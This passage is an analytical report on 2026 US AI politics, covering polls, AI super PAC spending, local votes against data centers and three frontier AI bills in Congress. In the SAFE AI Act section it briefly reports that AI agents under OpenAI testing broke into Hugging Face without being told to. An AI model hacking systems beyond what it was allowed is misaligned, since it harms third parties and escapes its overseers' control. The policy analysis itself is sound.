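After the assembly, an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026) reported that more than 60% of Americans, including 60% of Trump supporters, believe AI could destroy humanity. The article does not name the poll, so the figure should be treated with caution. If it is right, the two parties differ little on whether AI could cause extinction. YouGov's autumn survey found that they differ more on how serious the risks are.

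People can believe that AI could destroy humanity without worrying much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI, found in 2025 that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about the technology. The polls taken before and after September 2026 used different questions, so they can't show whether Coxon's warning changed many minds.

In an AP-NORC survey that repeated a question from a year earlier, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41%. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

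## Money and candidates in the 2026 elections

Elections show whether the worries about AI that people report in polls change their votes. The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in June. Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Gina Hinojosa of Texas campaigned against data centers and won in November.

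Voters may act on data centers but not on frontier safety, though these three races are weak evidence for that. Bores ran against other Democrats, while Brown and Hinojosa ran against Republicans in a terrible year for that party.

### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Bores, a state assemblyman, ran for the Manhattan seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Groups that want stricter AI rules spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). About $15 million of that came from Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic and its staff.

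On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to HR NEWS (2026). Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. Even so, outside groups spent slightly more to help Bores than Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent to stop him.

Leading the Future's attacks may not have caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher was already the favorite. Many observers thought the attacks had even helped Bores by letting him campaign as an enemy of the AI industry, according to an Intercept report that HR NEWS summarizes.

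The result was not a vote against frontier safety rules either, since Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Bores's defeat could scare a state legislator away from AI bills even if the ads didn't contribute to it. But the victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a republished Bloomberg story. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said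 AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### The two networks

Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a huge fund, attacked politicians who wanted strict rules, and rewarded friendly politicians in both parties. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican arm called American Mission. By late October 2026 it had raised about $126 million. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and Brockman and his wife, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026).

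Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit now needs less from other donors, who can give to the network's super PACs instead. Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave their own money to those super PACs.

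| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These totals, from the Bloomberg story, are higher than the candidate spending in federal records. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) cites a tally of those records showing $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from all groups on the other side. Bloomberg's totals probably include advertising that doesn't ask people to vote for or against anyone. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections.

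Leading the Future's win rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, mostly reflects its choice of races. A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending modest sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spread its money similarly, and it lost all three competitive general election races in which it backed Republicans.

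Public First's results depended mainly on party. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it backed a Republican, Scott Singer, against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. Moskowitz won, so in that race being a Democrat mattered more than which network backed a candidate.

The winning candidates backed by Leading the Future may not all vote as its donors hope. The group spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and Donalds then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, said AI "could also destroy our kids". But the industry mostly wants to block laws, which takes fewer votes than passing them, so even a few friendly senators could help.

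Public First did not always back the most populist candidate. It spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a primary challenge from the progressive Nida Allam.

### What the advertisements were about

Most of the networks' ads did not mention AI. In the early primaries, they were about immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026). Other common subjects were the cost of living and corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

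The ads focused on other issues because AI is a low priority for most voters. A super PAC that wants a particular AI policy needs its candidate to win, and an ad about health care will usually win more votes than one about model testing. Voters could not have known from these ads that the sponsors cared mainly about AI, so a win for one of these candidates is weak evidence of what voters want done about it.

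Democratic candidates had more reason to raise the subject themselves. According to a Politico count summarized in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), no Democratic ad mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024. In the 2026 campaign, 659 did, and another 387 attacked the big technology companies. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found such ads from Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor.

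The industry also ran ads promoting data centers. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, bought at least $2.5 million of television ads in Ohio that praised data centers for creating jobs for electricians and engineers. Data centers were a major issue in the state's Senate race, but the ads endorsed neither candidate.

### Why both networks held back in November

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. According to HR NEWS, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million when the campaign ended.

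Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers. If voters dislike a donor, the donation can hurt the candidate who receives it. But according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says primaries offer better value because early money helps candidates become known and shapes their views on AI.

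Both explanations are probably partly true. Most congressional districts are safe for one party, so the primary usually decides who wins the seat. Public First, whose support for stricter rules was popular, also spent little on the general election, so public dislike of AI can't be the whole reason. But a group that simply preferred primaries would have had less reason to finish with $20 million unspent. Losing donors after the Bores race may also have made Leading the Future more cautious.

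The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". A group supporting Democrats ran an ad claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign", according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The industry's support gave Andrews a campaign issue, though she also talked about children's online safety and phone-free schools.

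### Ohio, Texas and Utah

Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 and ran for the state's other seat in 2026. He made opposition to data centers central to his campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Husted had been lieutenant governor while the state granted developers more than $2.5 billion in tax exemptions, Slade, Stockton and colleagues write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Brown won, although Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate and the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million trying to defeat Brown.

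In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new data centers and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had already paused new connections to the grid. She will be the state's first Democratic governor in 31 years. But Democrats won nearly every statewide race that night, so her promise can't have been the only reason she won.

In Utah, J. Stuart Adams, the longtime president of the state senate, lost his Republican primary in June over local opposition to a planned data center complex on 40,000 acres, The New Republic reports. Adams may have had other weaknesses, but a national swing toward Democrats could not have defeated him in a contest among Republicans. His loss is therefore better evidence than Brown's or Hinojosa's win that a data center can end a political career.

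### How much of the result was about AI

In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as crucial or major in deciding their vote for Congress. Advocates have cited this figure as proof that AI helped decide the election, but, as in Pew's survey, voters could give the same rating to any number of other issues. When an October *New York Times*/Siena poll asked for the single most important issue, less than 1% named AI and data centers, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank.

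In Cato's state results, the share calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio and Texas, where Brown and Hinojosa had campaigned hard against data centers, were almost identical to the country as a whole. If their campaigns had made the issue much more important to voters, the figures there should have been higher. Voters who called the issue a crucial or major factor were also more likely to vote Democratic, but Democrats were already more worried about AI, so the issue may not have changed many of their votes.

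Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and that the rising cost of living and the war in Iran had also angered voters. In Ohio, Republicans lost the governorship as well as Husted's seat.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in Transformer the day after the election, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in "certain local races and ballot measures". This judgment has some credibility because the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Transformer's publisher, would benefit from the opposite conclusion. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

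Comparing similar districts is one way to separate the effect of AI from the national swing. Suppose Republicans won two districts by 8 points each in 2024. In 2026, the Democrat in one campaigns against data centers, while the Democrat in the other hardly mentions them.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 result | Republican by 8 | Republican by 8 |
| 2026 result | Democrat by 6 | Democrat by 3 |
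| Swing to Democrats | 14 points | 11 points |

The second district shows what the national swing would probably have done in the first. The campaign against data centers therefore seems to have added 3 points, but the Democrat would have won without it. Two districts can differ by 3 points for other reasons, so a researcher would need many such pairs, matched on past results, campaign spending and whether the incumbent was running.

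The method has two weaknesses. Candidates choose to campaign against data centers where people are already angry about them, so the estimate may not apply elsewhere. The comparison would also miss anger about AI if it hurt Republicans everywhere, because it would be part of the swing in the second district too. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI probably contributed to worries that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. That effect would be spread across the whole country.

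Comparing candidates on the same ballot avoids some of these problems. If Hinojosa did much better than Texas Democrats who rarely mentioned data centers, the state's mood could not explain the difference, though Abbott's unpopularity might.

Hashim does not compare swings, and the counts that advocates cite can't replace that comparison. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 candidates who supported a national data center moratorium won seats in Congress, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. They do not say how many such candidates lost, so their count doesn't give a success rate.

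Gage credits two super PACs that attack politicians close to the AI industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with defeating their targets in all 11 attempts, counting Husted twice. Nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, and Gage warns that here too the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. He lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the swing between the parties can't explain the result. That makes his loss better evidence than the other nine defeats that these groups' spending mattered. But he had nearly lost in 2022, before AI was an issue.

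### What the elections did for frontier safety

The elections did not directly change how any company trains, tests or releases frontier models. Bores's loss left the RAISE Act in place.

Other legislators who wrote AI laws did better than Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, beat Gabe Evans, the House sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act. Wiener's district is one of the most Democratic in the country, and Rutinel's law was about discrimination by automated systems, not frontier models. Still, their wins show that regulating AI does not have to end a politician's career, contrary to the lesson Leading the Future had hoped to teach with Bores.

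Public First had less success building Republican support. Carlos De La Cruz of Texas, one of the candidates it backed most heavily, lost, as did several other Republicans it supported. A frontier safety law would need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Democrats will have on their own.

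## Town votes on data centers in November 2026, and why people oppose them

On November 3, 2026, the day of the congressional elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. These results are easier to interpret than the races for Congress because the measures had no party label and no candidate whose other strengths or weaknesses could affect the vote. They show what voters in those towns wanted more clearly than why they wanted it, and the reasons matter for whether the same people would support frontier safety rules.

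### What voters decided

News reports give totals from 41 to 47 for the data center measures on ballots in November 2026. The most reliable count is 41, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Its *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts all 41 by type and place, and the National Law Review (2026) gives the same total. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists 45, probably because it added county records and local reporting to Ballotpedia's list. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gave an early count of 47, with two results still missing. Ballotpedia has another total of 47, but it covers the whole year, including six votes before November that also went against data centers (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

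All these counts agree on the one defeat for opponents, in Harwood, North Dakota. The table uses Ballotpedia's figures.

| Type of measure | Number | Places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, usually on large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Public vote required on big projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
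| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission for particular sites or deals | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

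Nine of the 41 measures were advisory. One of the strictest binding measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Ohio held 21 of the votes, in 18 communities, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the results. In the median community, between 76% and 77% of voters sided against data centers. The three closest results were 53% in Sprigg Township, 54.6% in Grove City and 60% in Monroe Township. All three measures covered large developments in general, as Harwood's did, while measures aimed only at data centers got more support. That suggests voters were more eager to stop data centers than to make all large projects harder to build. But many rural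 voters dislike zoning, which may explain the close results in the two townships.

Seven of Ohio's eight partial bans set the limit at 25 megawatts, and Urbana's set it at 7.5. The 25-megawatt limit comes from Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group that wants a statewide ban in the Ohio constitution. The group needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1 to reach the 2026 ballot, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. It fell short and is now aiming for 2027. According to the National Law Review, a threshold of 20 to 25 megawatts roughly separates ordinary data centers from the giant ones built for AI, though critics say it has no clear technical basis.

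However, a power cap is a poor way to protect electricity bills, because much of the cost reaches customers through regional auctions. A data center just outside the city limits would raise prices inside the city by the same amount. The caps work better against noise, traffic and the loss of farmland.

### From petition to ballot in Sunbury, Ohio

Amazon planned a $2 billion data center in Sunbury, a city in central Ohio. The site was a 1,200-acre industrial park that the city had set aside for technology businesses, which pay a lot of property tax and need few local services. WOSU's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously on April 15, 2026, to pause data centers until the end of January 2027. Officials wanted time to review the zoning code and study effects on health and safety.

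Residents at the meeting objected to noise, environmental damage and health risks. A man who said he worked in data centers told the council that Amazon would bring in its own staff and hire nobody local. Francesca Parker asked who would design the study and whether the outside experts had ties to developers. She said that without answers, the pause was "a management strategy". In WOSU's account, nobody brought up what AI itself might do.

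Some residents then drafted a ban as an amendment to the city charter, a kind of local constitution, which a council can't simply repeal. The county elections board verified their signatures, and on July 15 all six council members voted to put the amendment on the November ballot. The vote was not an endorsement of the ban, because the Ohio constitution requires a city to submit a valid petition to its voters, as 1808Delaware (2026), a local news site, points out.

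Sunbury's amendment, which bans data centers above 25 megawatts, passed with 79% of the vote. Amazon said it was "disappointed", according to Hafeez, in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*. Eleven days after the election, the city still didn't know whether the ban applied to Amazon's project. Trey Dockendorf, a resident who supported the ban, argued that it did, because the city had not yet approved a development agreement. His main objection to the project, he says in Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026), was that the site was "literally next door to some homes".

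The city manager described the limit as 25 megawatts "per month", which makes little sense because a megawatt measures how fast a building uses energy at a given moment. The amendment also refers to peak load, which a court could apply more easily.

### Projects that already had permission

The council in Trenton, in southwest Ohio, refused to certify a similar petition until the state supreme court ordered it to, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The ban passed with 80% of the vote. Nine days later Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, sued the city in federal court. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) reports that Prologis received its zoning certificate in December 2025, months before the petition, and that the company says it had spent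 more than $31 million by June. American law often protects owners who have spent heavily relying on a valid permit, which lawyers call a vested right.

The measures therefore apply mostly to future projects. Barry Blankenship, who led the Trenton campaign, had said so in July in WVXU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). He wanted the ban because the data center was close to a school, a park and several neighborhoods, and he said his objection was about "its location, not about what it is".

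Voters in Piqua passed a 25-megawatt ban with 67% of the vote and recalled three city commissioners, each with at least 70%. A year earlier, the commission had approved a $1 billion data center for Meta by an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had voted against the project, said in WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) that people who came to speak "had been ignored, made fun of, treated horribly". Urbana's voters recalled their mayor on the same day as the Piqua vote.

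Companies reacted within days. On November 5, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need and to publish new environmental plans, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A trade group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment, and local power and water. These promises address the complaints people made at the meetings, but neither they nor the 41 measures change how anyone trains, tests or releases a model. Since companies can build elsewhere, the new bans have probably done little to slow frontier AI.

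### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood is a town of fewer than 1,000 people about ten miles from Fargo. Applied Digital, a Texas company, is building a $3 billion, 280-megawatt AI campus there, with Oracle as the planned customer. The city council approved the project in September 2025, and construction began about three weeks after residents first heard of it. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. He told reporters he didn't regret signing it, because otherwise the project and its taxes would have gone to Fargo, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*.

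Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, thought the town should have had more time. His group collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the number it needed, for a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings before any large industrial project. The measure would not have affected the campus already under construction. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

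Town leaders had campaigned against the measure. The regional chamber of commerce said it would cost taxpayers $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). Councilman Chris Higgins warned that Applied Digital might try to take its land, and the tax revenue from it, out of the town. Swartz also blamed the town's ballot description of the measure, telling The Straits Times that after reading it, "even I would’ve voted no".

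Harwood expects about $1.65 million a year in property taxes from the campus, six times everything it collected in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. That is roughly $1,750 a year for each resident. Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived there for 40 years, backed the project after the local power cooperative told him it would not raise bills. He said he liked neither data centers nor AI but thought the deal was good for the town.

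So the industry's only win was a vote against extra paperwork for future projects, in a town that already had its data center and was looking forward to the revenue. Hankey himself said the measure was not a referendum on data centers.

### How fast opinion turned

Towns that vote on data centers are not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones, and people collect signatures where they are already angry. National polls avoid that problem and show nearly the same result.

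Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, has the longest comparable polling record. In the late summer of 2025, 42% of the registered voters it polled opposed a data center near them and 43% were in favor. Nine months later, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. Gallup found a similar jump in opposition, from 47% in late 2025 to 70% in May 2026, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*.

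| Poll | Date | Oppose a data center nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Late summer 2025 | 42% |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | 47% |
| Gallup | May 2026 | 70% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 72% |
| Network exit polls | November 2026 | 76% |

Nearly all the rise in opposition came in the winter and spring of 2025–26, with only a slight increase since. The pollsters sampled different groups, so gaps of three or four points between their results mean little. But two of them found about the same rise, so it probably isn't due to a quirk of one questionnaire.

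Opposition was somewhat milder in a Pew survey, where six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area and 58% said they disliked politicians who supported building one near them. In Ohio, where towns voted heavily for bans, an Ohio Northern University poll published in October found 55% of adults opposed to data centers in their communities. The gap between that and the 76% in the median town shows how unusual the voting towns were, though some people who are unsure in a poll probably don't vote on the question.

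Opposition crosses party lines. Mother Jones reports that a majority of Republicans oppose new data centers in their communities, despite President Trump's support for building them. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio poll, found little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas. Democrats are more pessimistic about AI itself, though. In the exit polls, nearly two-thirds of Democrats expected AI to do society more harm than good, compared with 57% of all voters, according to MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026).

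### The reasons people give

In May 2026, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their reasons in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. Two of the categories were about AI. In one, 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI, and in the other, 13% raised specific concerns about it. Gallup didn't say how many people fell into both, so the share who mentioned AI was between 14% and 27%, and at least 73% didn't mention it.

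A Fox News poll in July asked voters for their "primary reason" for opposing data centers. Masley, who has collected much of this evidence, reports that most chose the immediate effects of the buildings over concerns about AI in general.

Masley thinks the backlash is almost entirely homegrown, having examined the suggestion by some supporters of AI that China is behind it. Ben Green, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of Michigan, says anyone who doubts the backlash is real should go to a town hall (Hindi 2026, in *Green*).

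### Buildings, distrust or populism

Masley's explanation is the simplest. He thinks people oppose data centers because of what they believe the buildings do to water, power and neighborhoods, and that they learned much of it from years of alarming and often misleading news coverage. He offers three comparisons in support:

- Most Americans like the companies that build the largest data centers. Only 5% strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Meta does worse, at 22%, but more people still like it than dislike it.
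- Amazon warehouses are among the most popular large buildings in America. Someone who wanted to strike at Amazon would have good reason to oppose those too.
- The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since 2023, while support for data centers collapsed within a year.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because steady distrust of AI could still produce sudden opposition. A person could have distrusted AI since 2023 but had nothing to vote against until a developer proposed a data center. The warehouse comparison also has a gap, because an Amazon warehouse delivers parcels to the people who live around it, while most of a data center's benefits go elsewhere.

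Masley also reports that AI data centers poll noticeably worse than traditional ones, which counts against his argument. Either some people object to the AI, or they know that AI data centers are much larger.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the 2025 moratorium fight closely, thinks most of the stated complaints about data centers are not the real reasons people oppose them. He argues that data centers combine things people already distrust, including AI, big technology companies, big money, the collection of personal data, and new construction that brings few jobs. He thinks people decide to oppose them first and then pick whatever reason is available. His main evidence is that data centers poll worse than coal plants, which shorten the lives of people nearby, and that rebutting the complaints persuades few opponents. He attributes the sudden rise in opposition to people copying their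 neighbors, AI becoming visible in daily life, and companies running out of willing towns.

But persuasion can also fail because voters think the developer is lying. If they sincerely believe that a data center will drain their wells, their complaint is still about the wells even when the developer's rebuttal doesn't convince them. People may also rank a data center below a coal plant because they have read about data centers every week for a year and have not thought about coal plants.

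Jasmine Sun, the journalist who defined AI populism, spent part of 2026 interviewing residents, workers and politicians in Wisconsin and Michigan. In *No data centers in my backyard*, she writes that people told her "I don't believe them" whether the company promised closed-loop cooling, millions in taxes or a thousand jobs. Sun suspects that the technical details of these deals mostly don't matter, and concludes that AI populism is more about populism than about AI.

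Her account fits Piqua, where voters were at least as keen to remove the commissioners as to ban the data centers, although the recalls covered only three wards. It also fits Tucson, where opponents kept fighting after the developer had cut almost all of its water use. It even fits Harwood, where Kerkvliet trusted the assurance that his bills wouldn't rise because it came from his own power cooperative, which had no data center to sell.

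Interviews can also be unrepresentative, because the people most willing to talk to a visiting journalist tend to be those who care most. A resident who would accept a data center in return for lower taxes may not attend the meeting.

### What stated reasons can and cannot show

The Gallup answers give a reasonable minimum for how many people oppose data centers at least partly because of AI. If 70% of Americans oppose a local data center, and 14% to 27% of those opponents mention AI, the minimum is between 10% and 19% of all Americans. That is a sizeable minority, but many of them may be worried about jobs or misinformation, and the figures don't show how many are worried about frontier risks.

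The true number could be higher, because people don't always list every reason. A question about the "primary reason" leaves out all the others. If 100 opponents each cared most about electricity and almost as much about AI, such a poll would show that none of them opposed data centers because of AI. An open question like Gallup's is better, but many people give only one reason.

The setting also affects which reasons people give. A zoning board can consider noise, traffic and water but has no power over AI, so a resident who wants to win will talk about those issues. That may be why AI came up so little in Sunbury and Trenton. It doesn't explain the Gallup answers, since those respondents weren't trying to persuade a board.

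The reasons people give for opposing data centers don't prove that addressing those complaints would end their opposition. The obvious test is to correct a belief and see whether people change their minds. In one survey, 31% of respondents became more supportive after learning that a data center would reuse the same water for ten years. Masley cited this as a 31-point rise in support, then withdrew the point when a reader noticed the mistake. Those respondents could all have moved from "strongly oppose" to "somewhat oppose", which would have left total opposition unchanged.

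A better experiment would describe a building with the same size, power use and taxes to everyone, and vary one detail at random. Some people would read that it stored hospital records, others that it trained AI models. The difference in opposition would measure how much AI itself matters. Varying whether the description came from the developer or the local power company would measure distrust in the same way.

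Until someone runs such an experiment, the most likely answer is a mixture of sincere complaints about the buildings and distrust. The complaints seem sincere because so many people raise them without prompting, and because Harwood's voters accepted a project once they were reassured about bills and promised revenue. Distrust explains why the same reassurances fail in other places. Fear of losing control of AI seems to play little part. Masley and Mowshowitz agree on this, though they disagree about almost everything else here and both worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Masley called his conclusion disappointing, and Mowshowitz said it pained him to think that the risk of extinction had so little to do with the opposition so far.

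Masley warns campaigners not to assume that opponents of data centers secretly share their cause, but he thinks a politician could later persuade people that the fight had always been about something larger than the buildings.

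## What reached Congress, the White House and the courts by December 2026

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had written three serious bills on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place, whereas in May 2025 the House had voted to stop states from enforcing any AI law for ten years.

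### Trahan's FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on June 4, 2026. That draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how AI is built. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, attacked the freeze.

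In July, Trahan and Obernolte moved the rules for frontier models into a separate bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), ten times the threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill.

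According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers would have to disclose details of these models, prepare for severe risks, notify the authorities when something goes wrong, and open their work to outside reviewers. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that a company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

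On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a tougher version. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it expands incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The government would still not set safety standards that every model has to meet, so this is the mildest of the three proposals.

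The revision also changed how the bill treats state laws. The July text barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". Trahan has lost Republican support over this change. Obernolte had not joined the new bill by early December, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

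### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Independent organizations would test models, as under FRONTIER, but a developer would also need the government's approval before releasing a model.

FRONTIER lets a company go ahead unless the government stops it, while MONITOR requires it to wait for approval. An understaffed regulator would therefore miss dangerous models under FRONTIER and delay harmless ones under MONITOR.

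### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She wrote it with Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California. They published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December, but they have not introduced the bill.

It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and before release. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so a rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

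The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, limit the inputs it uses to develop them, or maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The liability bill is the most ambitious of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For instance, OpenAI would presumably have had to compensate Hugging Face for the July break-in, even though nobody told the agents to hack the company.

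The main weakness is the timetable. The secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act would start 18 months later, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027.

### Anthropic's draft

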